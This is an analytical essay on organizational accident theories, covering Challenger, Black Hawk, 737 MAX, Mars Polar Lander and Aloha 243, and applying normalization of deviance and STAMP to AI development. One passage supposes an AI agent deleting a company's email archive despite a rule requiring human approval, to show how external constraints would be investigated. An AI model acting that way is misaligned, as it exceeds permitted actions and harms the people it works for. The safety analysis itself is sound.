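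Even the date of a well-known case can be uncertain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account placed this on 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of that alarm and a newly released note in which Odom says he monitored the June conference call. If the later date is right, Brzezinski was about to call the president about an alarm that, on Hart and Goldwater's account, every command post had dismissed within minutes. That would be evidence against their view that the system had worked properly.

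The number of independent safeguards left when a near-miss ended is a better measure of its severity than whether disaster followed. In June 1980 many were left, including blank satellite and radar displays, several sceptical command posts and the president, whom nobody had yet called. At Goldsboro, by Jones's account, one was left. Investigators can often count the remaining safeguards from technical records, without guessing how a general would have reacted, but the count will be too high if those safeguards share a weakness.

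### Sagan's verdict and his critics

Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory much better than its rival. In a conference abstract, also titled *Limits of safety*, he gave three reasons. Because the systems were complex, redundant safety devices often produced hidden common-cause failures. Because they were tightly coupled, one failure quickly led to others. Members of the organizations also had their own interests to protect, which limited what they learned from accidents. He expected countries with new nuclear forces to run even greater risks.

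Sagan's evidence shows that the safeguards were weaker than officials believed, and that the excellent safety record was a poor guide to how safe the forces were. He did not claim that an accidental war had been likely in any particular year. His conclusion is more modest than Perrow's claim of inevitability, and better supported.

In his 1994 reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte complained that Sagan had turned descriptions of a few unusual organizations into a general theory that promised safety, which the Berkeley group had never offered. This is partly fair, since the group had not studied nuclear command or said that its findings would apply there. But if high reliability research makes no prediction about a disciplined, well-funded organization that practises constantly, it is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust such an organization with a dangerous technology.

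Sagan's method also has the opposite weakness to that of the Berkeley group, which found good habits in organizations it had chosen for their good records. Sagan searched the archives for near-misses and found bad habits. His search left out much routine success, as Hart and Goldwater's 147 evaluations illustrate. A fairer comparison would need a sample of ordinary days, or of alarms that officers handled well, but the military did not keep records that make such a sample easy to draw.

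The theories also explain different parts of the cases. Interactive complexity explains Thule and the take-off of the Pacific command post well. It adds little to the explanation of the bear incident at Duluth, in which one wire led to the wrong alarm and a phone call revealed the mistake. Sagan documented most thoroughly that officials who control both the weapons and the record of their own mistakes have reasons to blame organizational failures on broken parts. Neither complexity nor coupling explains this finding, which is much like what Perrow had said of Babcock & Wilcox after Three Mile Island.

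## Normalization of deviance and organizational drift

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner asked why capable people can see warning signs for years before a disaster and carry on. Working mainly from official inquiries into accidents, he argued that large accidents usually begin with a "failure of foresight". During an incubation period, which can last years, events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard build up, and nobody puts them together. In 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales and killed 144 people, most of them children. Heaps had slid there before and residents had complained, but the coal industry associated danger with work underground.

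Inquiries rarely record what people believed at the time, so Turner could say little about how such beliefs form. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had much better material when she studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, because investigators had made NASA hand over its documents on the part that failed.

### Nine years of accepted damage

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the accident (1986) concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had first failed to recognize the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. To the public, managers seemed to have risked lives to keep to a schedule.

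Vaughan at first believed that the Challenger launch was a case of organizational misconduct. She was comparing such cases and wanted one from outside business. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that in the thirteenth month of her research she checked three alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had followed the rules. In 1985, for example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before every later flight. The Commission took this to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, however, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place.

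She then reconstructed the decisions about the joint one by one. The table gives the main steps.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Leon Ray, a NASA technician, writes that making no change to the joint is unacceptable | A team that includes Ray carries out design changes he had listed |
| November 1981 | Hot gas erodes an O-ring on the second shuttle flight | Engineers find a local cause; flights continue |
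| December 1982 | NASA rates the joint Criticality 1, meaning that it has no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle | Flights continue |
| January 1985 | Gas gets past O-rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) | Engineers judge the risk acceptable |
| July 1985 | NASA imposes the launch constraint after a backup O-ring erodes | A manager waives it before each later flight |

Each time, the engineers went through the same sequence:

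1. They found damage and treated it as a sign of possible danger.
2. They formally recorded that the risk had increased.
3. They studied the damage and ran tests and calculations.
4. They formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, and the decision became a precedent for the next one.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually comes to accept a departure from its safety standard because no disaster has followed. The original standard allowed no erosion, but once engineers had accepted some, they compared new damage with the amount they had already accepted. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, gave an example of this reasoning. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Because tests suggested that a ring failed only when cut as deep as its full radius, NASA claimed a "safety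 factor of three". Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

Even with a 4 per cent chance of disaster on each launch, the shuttle would have had about a 38 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last, so their success was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

Vaughan attributed the pattern to three causes, none of them sufficient alone. The first was a set of beliefs about the joint that the engineers had come to share. Anomalies were normal on an experimental vehicle, and most early flights showed no booster damage, so each case looked local and fixable.

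The second was what she called the culture of production. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress a reusable "space bus" that would largely pay for itself by launching satellites, so its income depended on frequent flights. Engineers also learned in training to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes, because a sunken booster was an expensive loss, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

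She called the third "structural secrecy", meaning that the division of work kept people from understanding a danger even though nobody was hiding it. At the lowest level of NASA's pre-launch review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the review covered two pages in ten minutes. Outside safety reviewers visited infrequently and relied on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

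### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast temperature for the next morning was far lower than at any previous launch. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer, recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that a colleague warned him of a forecast of 18°F (−8°C). Thiokol and NASA arranged an emergency teleconference among 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida.

Thiokol's engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when costly launch preparations would begin. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the boosters had flown. NASA managers found errors in the charts that contradicted the recommendation, and they challenged it harshly. The managers later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed,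 Panel Says* (1986).

Thiokol then asked for time to confer and muted its line. One executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the line reopened, Thiokol recommended launching. Participants elsewhere did not know that engineers in Utah still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites had been expecting a cancellation. Some people with relevant knowledge stayed silent because they felt they lacked the rank or had not worked on the boosters recently enough. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, testified that his "reporting chain" did not require him to pass Thiokol's concerns to the top launch officials.

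A simple chart might have stopped the launch. By the Commission's count, heat had damaged O-rings in the main booster joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033

This is about one in 300, although choosing the cut-off after seeing the data makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The engineers missed the pattern because they focused on the damaged flights, one of which had launched at 75°F. The trend is visible only when the undamaged flights, nearly all of them warm, are included. Two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, drew the chart after the accident.

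### Mistake or calculation

Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), rejected the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly break rules when the expected benefit exceeds the expected penalty. She found no broken rules in NASA's shuttle launch decisions and no intention to harm anyone. If she is right, heavier punishment would do little to prevent similar accidents, because people who believe they are following the rules do not expect a penalty. Replacing the managers would also do little, because their successors would face the same budget and schedule.

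Vaughan's evidence for the years before 1986 is strong. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments that called the booster joint an acceptable risk. The Commission missed much of this agreement about the risk. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed it to testify. The Commission also reported that NASA engineers had judged the joint's design unacceptable, whereas Leon Ray had written that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable.

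Vaughan's explanation fits the night before the launch less well. It is supported by the fact that all but one of the Thiokol engineers expected more damage, not a catastrophe. But, as Perrow emphasized, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers while a major customer was pressing them. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most strongly, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." Normalization explains why the objectors had so little evidence ready and why NASA expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, but the managers were still responsible for their decision.

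### The Black Hawk shootdown

Vaughan's engineers all signed the documents that recorded their drift, but Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became an organizational scholar, described a case in which separate groups drifted apart. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. The crew of an American radar aircraft had been in contact with the Black Hawks but did not intervene.

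The written orders should have prevented this. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters flew there so often that it had become routine for them to enter first. Inside the zone, the helicopters also kept using the radio channel and electronic identification code meant for aircraft outside it. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook called the process practical drift. Planners write rules for a closely coordinated operation. In quiet periods each group adjusts them to suit its own work, and nothing goes wrong because the groups seldom depend on one another. When they suddenly do, each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

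In Vaughan's case, NASA's engineers reviewed and recorded every departure from the original standard, whereas in Snook's nobody reviewed the helicopter crews' habits as a whole. A safety audit for missing paperwork could have found the problem in Iraq but would have found nothing wrong at NASA. The Air Force court-martialled one officer from the radar aircraft, and the jury acquitted him.

### Drift towards the safety boundary

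In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a general model of why work drifts. He pictured daily work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries, which mark where the organization goes bankrupt, where staff have more work than they will accept, and where accidents happen. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures move work towards the accident boundary. Safety campaigns push it back, but they have to counter pressures that act every day.

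People can sense the first two boundaries through the accounts and their own fatigue, but they often discover the third only by crossing it. Rasmussen added that one person's boundary can depend on what others are doing. A group that normally keeps a safe distance may no longer be safe if another group has used up its own margin unnoticed, which is roughly what happened over Iraq.

In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker emphasized how small each step toward failure can be. His best-known example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after the threads on a mechanism that moves the tailplane wore away for lack of grease. The interval between lubrications had grown from about 300 flying hours for early aircraft of this family to about 2,550. Ten increases of about a quarter each would produce that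 growth. Each extension could look cautious if reviewers compared it with the previous interval and saw no accidents.

Rasmussen's model describes the pressures on an organization but gives no way to calculate how close it is to an accident. Dekker's example is easier to check because the intervals are on record. Both explain why an organization might move towards danger without anyone deciding that it should.

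### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Boeing, much of the pressure came from a rival, whereas in the cases so far it came mostly through the organization's own managers or habits. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the 737 MAX to the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the 737's main competitor. Boeing chose to fit bigger engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it allowed regulators to certify the MAX as a variant, so airlines could avoid costly simulator training for their pilots.

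The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in rare conditions. During development, engineers gave MCAS more power over the tailplane and let it act on a single sensor. They judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

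Oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was also weak. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing also argued that MCAS had performed well on the KC-46, a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

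Organizational failure and structure are hard to separate here. Boeing did not have sole control over its rival's product, the airlines' wish to avoid training or the delegation of certification, and any manufacturer in its position would have faced the same pressures. Airbus competed for the same orders, and European regulators also relied on manufacturers for much of the checking, without a comparable disaster, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the A320 sits higher off the ground and took the bigger engines more easily. On the single-agent test, if a company counts as an agent, Boeing could have removed much of the danger alone by making MCAS compare the aircraft's two existing sensors, as it did after the crashes. Structure explains why Boeing wanted to avoid changes that might require training, but not why so few people inside or outside the company stopped the resulting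 unsafe design, which was an organizational failure.

### Four mechanisms and the AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies developing the most advanced AI models are drifting in the same way, however capable their models become. They draw four mechanisms from the literature on organizational failure, illustrate them with three disasters, and look for each mechanism in AI development.

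| Mechanism | Historical example | Claimed counterpart in AI | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Schedule pressure before *Challenger* | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety testing look like delay | Writing on AI races |
| False assurance from prior success | Flights that survived O-ring erosion | People treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety | Critiques of benchmarks; the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 |
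| Structural secrecy | Unreported workarounds before Three Mile Island | Safety findings do not reach the people who decide on releases | Public resignations of safety researchers |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees certifying for the FAA | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies | The companies' published policies and studies of them |

The evidence in the last column varies a great deal. Self-regulation is publicly documented, but "erosion" implies that strong independent oversight once existed, and Barkett and colleagues call AI governance embryonic. AI companies have never had an equivalent of the FAA to weaken, so the comparison with Boeing shows how self-certification can go wrong but is not evidence of drift.

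Some researchers resigned saying that their employer put products ahead of safety, but these resignations are ambiguous evidence of structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how warnings lose force as they move up an organization. If executives heard the warnings and released the product anyway, the case is closer to the "amoral calculator" explanation that Vaughan rejected, or to an honest disagreement about risk.

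The claim about production pressure has the weakest support. Barkett and colleagues write that people who argue for caution must now overcome those who argue for speed, as at NASA. They cite four works for this, but three date from 2014 to 2018, before the current commercial race, and one of those three is a mathematical model of a race. The pressure is plausible, but these works cannot show who bears the burden of proof inside a company in 2026.

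The paper also says that mechanisms that appeared one at a time in the historical cases appear together in AI. This misdescribes *Challenger*, because Vaughan's explanation depends on several causes acting at once. The paper's reading of Boeing, in which a commercial culture overrode engineers who knew the risks, also fits poorly with normalization of deviance, in which people sincerely believe they are safe.

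Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", since resignations, revised safety policies and gaps between tests and real use could equally come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI companies discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, and that an O-ring is easier to inspect than a model's properties. The paper draws on investigations for its historical claims but relies mainly on analogy to diagnose AI companies.

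Its most useful proposal is a way to test the analogy. If companies are learning, revisions to their safety policies should follow new safety information and make the thresholds clearer or stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitors' moves and loosen the policies. Anyone can check this against published policies. But rivals release models so often that nearly every revision will come soon after a competitor's launch, so researchers would have to fix their coding rules in advance and look closely at what changed.

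Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies have safety staff who can stop a release and who work outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. They also recommend releasing in stages, with positive evidence of safety required before each one. That requirement would reverse the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced in January 1986.

### Were the hazards known?

Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School and his colleagues make the stronger claim that the hazards behind famous, seemingly unforeseeable disasters were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon" for social, political and economic reasons. They list six lessons that AI developers have yet to learn: organizations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and pass responsibility to users and operators.

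Kroll and colleagues rely mostly on case studies published by others. A selection of these cases shows that they support the six lessons better than the claim that people knew.

| Case | What people knew beforehand | Known and ignored? |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023 | Its risk staff had found that rising interest rates threatened its bonds; the bank changed the model's assumptions instead | Yes |
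| Instagram | A former employee testified that its owner, Meta, ignored its own research on harm to teenage girls | Yes, on her account |
| *Challenger* | Engineers knew about the damage and judged it acceptable | Damage known, danger misjudged |
| US health-care algorithm | Its developers worried about bias but did not see that using past spending to measure need would underrate Black patients | No |
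| Shuttle flight STS-124 | A crack made a diode behave like a capacitor, and control units read the same sensors differently | No sign that anyone foresaw it |

Kroll and colleagues also follow Perrow in saying that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. This seems to conflict with the claim that the hazards were well known. Both can be true if some people knew and the designers did not, as is often the case, but then the cause is poor communication, not deliberate neglect. They also link the loss of the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968 to a shortened overhaul, but investigators never established why it sank.

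The paper is more convincing about AI when it discusses practices than when it compares disasters. Treating a benchmark score as proof that a product is safe repeats a mistake that safety engineers identified long ago, because the score describes a component and gives little information about how it is used. Kroll and colleagues also point to a partial remedy, the error budget, which teams that run large online services often use. A service with a promised availability of 99.9 per cent may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once it has used up that time, the team stops launching new features. Managers commit to the limit before they know which launch it will delay. The budget helps prevent drift because teams measure each month against the original promise, not against the previous month. It works for outages because they are frequent and easy to count. A company cannot set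 a monthly allowance for catastrophes, so it would need a limit on something that happens more often, such as unexplained test failures.

### Hindsight and selection

Everyone who studies a disaster knows how it ended, and Vaughan showed how this knowledge misled the Commission. It picked out alarming words such as "acceptable risk" from the booster charts without noticing that the same words appeared on the charts for other parts of the shuttle. She reduced the problem by following the decisions in the order they were made and asking what each person knew at the time, but she too chose to study the boosters because they had failed.

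Over 700 other shuttle parts had the same top criticality rating as the booster joint, and NASA accepted flaws in many parts through the process Vaughan describes. Most of these flaws never caused a disaster. The process can therefore explain how NASA came to fly with a dangerous joint, but it cannot by itself distinguish that joint from flaws that were harmless or that engineers had judged correctly. NASA was also still able to postpone launches, since the engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay to another flight.

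Studying only organizations that failed makes the mechanisms look more dangerous than they may be. Barkett and colleagues defend their choice of cases by arguing that only a disaster produces such full records, and say the cases show how drift operates, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The review sampled research that applied Vaughan's concept, so it shows the concept is widely usable. Nobody knows how many organizations drift without ever having an accident. Some departures from the rules are improvements, like the new methods aircraft carrier crews adopted after trying them out.

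The hardest objection is that people can identify drift only after the accident. Vaughan has a partial answer: she ended her 1996 book by warning that NASA was again cutting budgets and that its system would produce another accident. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return, after a piece of foam insulation had damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles before, and in *System Effects* Vaughan reports that the investigation board found the same pattern as with the O-rings, in which people no longer saw routine anomalies as signs of danger. Her prediction is impressive but not decisive, because about 40 flights separated her book from the accident, and even at a constant risk of 1 per cent per flight the chance of losing a shuttle was about one in three. The board had also consulted Vaughan, so its agreement with her was not independent.

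Auditors can measure some drift before an accident. They could have plotted Alaska Airlines' lubrication intervals or counted NASA's waivers, for example. They can use such records to see how far an organization has moved from its original standard, but engineers still have to test whether the new practice is safe. Drift is harder to measure at AI companies because many of their safety standards are only a few years old and the companies revise them often, which leaves no settled baseline.

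## Inadequate control, incomplete knowledge and software procurement as causes

An auditor can measure drift only against a sound standard, and sometimes nobody set one. The engineers may have left out an important rule, relied on a reasonable but false belief, or written the specification without asking the people who would use the equipment.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-wrote the critical review of Perrow and the Berkeley group, developed her theory largely to explain accidents that involve software. Her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. Engineers had told the programmers that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer had just added a catalyst to the reactor and was beginning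 to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every part, including the software, had worked as specified.

Leveson's model is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that keeps a system out of danger. In this model, an accident happens when the people and machines in control do not adequately enforce such constraints. At the reactor, the constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does, so the software should always have opened the water valve first.

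They enforce them through control loops. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. Leveson listed four conditions for control:

1. The controller has a goal.
2. It can affect the process.
3. It has a model of the process, either in software or in someone's head.
4. It can find out what state the process is in.

At Three Mile Island, a misleading light on the control panel gave the operators the wrong idea about the relief valve (condition 4), so their understanding of the reactor was wrong (condition 3) and they operated working pumps incorrectly. Leveson applied the same conditions to every level above the machine. A regulator controls a company through rules and learns about it through reports, and a legislature controls the regulator in much the same way.

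Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, turned the model into STPA, a method of finding hazards before an accident. An analyst asks whether each command in each loop could be unsafe in any of four ways. The examples here come from accidents already described.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The radar aircraft's crew did not stop the F-15s from attacking the Black Hawks |
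| The controller gives a command that creates a danger | MCAS pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX |
| The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | Uber's software held back braking for one second |
| The controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long | Operators at Three Mile Island cut back the injection pumps |

### Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example of an accident without a broken part is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999 while landing. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. Unfolding the legs during the descent produced brief false signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told only that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software switched off the descent engines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, this probably happened about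 130 feet (40 metres) up, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 mph.

That sequence is a reconstruction. The review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, found compelling evidence for it, but SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that no flight data confirmed it and that the board could not rule out other causes. The data were missing because of an earlier decision, discussed in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), to send no telemetry during the descent.

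Even assuming the reconstruction is right, people described the cause differently. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) attributed the loss to a software fault, compounded by poor testing. A line that discarded any signal received before the final approach would have saved the lander. Leveson replies that the programmers had included everything they were asked for. She placed the error in the design of the whole spacecraft, because nobody had accounted for how the legs and the engine software would affect each other.

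Whether the software met its specification depends on which document one reads. The requirements for the spacecraft as a whole said that the software should not use the touchdown sensors until shortly before landing, but the more detailed software requirements did not mention the false signals. An organizational explanation also fits. Thomas Young, who chaired an outside review, said in a statement carried by SpaceNews that experienced oversight, sufficient testing and independent analysis can prevent such mistakes. The review estimated that NASA's failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30 per cent.

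### Whether inadequate control explains anything

Leveson defined accidents as the result of inadequate control, so an investigator who uses STAMP will find inadequate control after any accident. She also expected to find "contributions at each level", from the operator to the legislature. An explanation that fits every accident cannot show how accidents differ, so on this reading STAMP is closer to a vocabulary than a theory.

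The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how difficult it is to single out one cause of an accident. Air traffic control had cleared the crew to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed "R", Rozo's symbol on his chart, but the flight computer matched it to a beacon near Bogotá called Romeo and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson listed seven explanations for the mistake, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, the airline's training, a mismatch between the chart and the computer, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each was enough to explain what happened. She concluded that the choice of a single cause may reveal more about the investigator than about the accident.

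That is a good argument against naming one cause too quickly, but a regulator with a limited budget still has to decide which of the seven to fix first. Leveson reported that her team could easily rank its recommendations once it had a complete STAMP model, and that its models were more complete than the official accident reports. Her evidence was an informal trial of the method on several accidents by its inventors. Any method that covers every level will also produce a longer list of factors, whether or not the extra ones mattered.

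STAMP is more informative when analysts use it before an accident, because their predictions can then be wrong. An analyst who applied the four questions to Uber's braking commands would have had to ask when a one-second delay could kill somebody, and the specification contained the answer. Leveson also adopted the French researcher Jacques Leplat's claim that accidents cluster where two controllers share a process or where their areas meet. In his study of the steel industry, 67 per cent of technical incidents that damaged equipment occurred in areas where groups worked together, although these were a small share of all areas. The loss of the Milstar satellite, caused by an error in a file loaded into its launch rocket's software, fits the pattern. Nobody had tested the software with the file the rocket would use, because everyone assumed someone else was doing it.

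### System safety applied to AI

Engineers define a failure as a departure from requirements. Leveson concluded that where nobody has specified or even assumed any requirements, "there can be no failure", since any behaviour is acceptable. Machine-learned systems are close to this situation because they acquire their behaviour from training data, and nobody writes down what they should do in every circumstance. Investigators of the Mars Polar Lander loss could compare the code with the requirements, but after an accident with a large language model they may have little to compare its behaviour with.

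An investigator who used STAMP would therefore look at the constraints around the model. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email and requires that the agent never delete a message without a person's approval. A simple program can enforce the rule by blocking the command, even if nobody understands why the agent issued it. If the agent deleted the email archive anyway, the investigator would ask whether anyone had stated the constraint, what was supposed to enforce it, and whether anybody would have seen the deletions in time to stop them.

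Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology did much to bring this approach to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he drew seven lessons from Leveson's work, including that developers should focus on eliminating hazards from the whole system rather than on making its components more reliable. Kroll and colleagues object on the same grounds to benchmark scores, robustness checks and tests for "alignment". Following Dobbe, they add that many current techniques conflate safety with better functioning.

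Some AI developers accept part of this. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at Google, find that existing evaluations focus on the model and neglect how people and institutions interact with it. They also expect more accidents from badly specified or misinterpreted instructions as assistants become more autonomous. In STAMP, such an instruction is an unsafe command from a human controller, so neither the user nor the model has to be considered faulty.

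The approach is weaker where nobody can state the constraint precisely. "Do not delete without approval" is easy to check, but "do not give dangerous medical advice" is not. A company would probably enforce the latter with a second machine-learned model, which nobody would have fully specified either. Leveson's third condition is a further problem, because a person who supervises an automated controller needs an accurate model of how it behaves. She cited surveys in which many operators of advanced systems did not understand their automation, and with machine learning the designers often do not understand it either. Controls around the model therefore cannot replace research on the model itself, which Kroll and colleagues regard as too dominant.

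### Epistemic accidents and Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Leveson's method assumes that careful engineers could have identified the missing constraint. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, doubted that they always can. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), he described epistemic accidents, which happen because engineers held a belief about their technology that was reasonable at the time but false.

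His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off. A flight attendant was swept out and died. The pilots landed on Maui with everyone else alive.

Boeing had expected the metal skin to crack eventually and had designed for it. Reinforcing straps divided the skin into small panels. A growing crack was supposed to reach a strap, turn and open a flap, which would let the cabin pressure out gently and alert the crew. Boeing had tested this by driving blades into a pressurized section of fuselage to represent one large crack surrounded by sound metal, and the skin behaved as predicted.

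The Aloha aircraft, by contrast, was 19 years old and had made almost 90,000 flights, mostly short hops in warm, salty air. Its skin had stretched each time the cabin pressurized. The glue in a joint between skin panels had failed, which put the load on the rivets, and tiny cracks had formed at many rivet holes in a row. When the cracks joined, the skin tore past the straps almost at once.

Downer's explanation does not depend on bad luck or bad management. His argument goes roughly as follows:

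1. Engineers cannot test a technology in every condition it will meet, so they have to judge which tests are similar enough to real use.
2. Those judgements rest on theories and assumptions that engineers also cannot check completely.
3. Some of these judgements will therefore be wrong, however careful the engineers are.
4. In some cases, only an accident will reveal the mistake.

Downer agreed with Perrow that some accidents are unavoidable, but for a different reason, and the practical implications differ too.

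| | System accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated | A well-founded belief is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Recurrence | Unlikely, because the combination is rare | Likely, until engineers correct the belief |
| Lesson for engineers | Little beyond the one case | Often a great deal |

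An epistemic accident may involve no fault in the ordinary sense, because nobody could have recognized the defect with the knowledge available at the time. In hindsight the joint was defective, but a Boeing engineer in the 1960s who checked it against the accepted theory and test results would have approved it, and so would an engineer at another company. The organization need not have failed either. It can share information perfectly and still spread a false belief, because the warning that would have corrected the belief does not yet exist.

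Aloha 243 fits this description only in part. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the failed glue and the cracks, and it criticized the airline's management. Boeing had known for years that the glue in the joints of early 737s was unreliable. In 1987 it advised airlines to inspect the joints, but the FAA made inspection compulsory for only some of the joints. Those are organizational failures. Downer can reply that people gave the warnings low priority because they believed that a crack would at worst cause a controlled loss of pressure. That explains why nobody hurried, but a competent inspection would have prevented the accident even if people were wrong about the straps. The false belief explains the size of the hole better than it explains the poor condition of the aircraft.

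For a machine-learned system, Downer's approach directs attention to the belief that connects the tests with actual use. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 10,000 test tasks and it does nothing harmful. If those tasks were a random sample of real ones, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful actions was below about 3 in 10,000, because:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

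An agent that carries out a million tasks a day could still act harmfully up to 300 times a day. And if users bring tasks unlike the test tasks, as Aloha's climate and short flights were unlike the conditions in Boeing's test, the figure is almost useless.

Downer's category requires that the false belief was reasonable, so AI developers cannot easily use it as an excuse. Aircraft engineers had decades of evidence that metal behaved as their theory predicted. A developer who admits that nobody can fully explain a model has much weaker grounds for assuming that it will behave in use as it did in testing. Uber's crash does not qualify either, since its own operators were already familiar with pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

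### The gap between those who build military software and those who use it

Leveson and Downer both focus on what engineers specified or believed, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks whom they consulted. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that Perrow's theory and high reliability theory both look mainly at what armed forces do with a system once they have it, although contractors made many of the decisions that affect safety years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage.

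The US military has traditionally bought software through the waterfall model, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, coding and testing in that order. Operators mostly see the system at the end. Ding argues that this causes accidents by producing confusing displays, leaving hazards undiscovered that a user would have noticed, and revealing other hazards once the design is too expensive to change.

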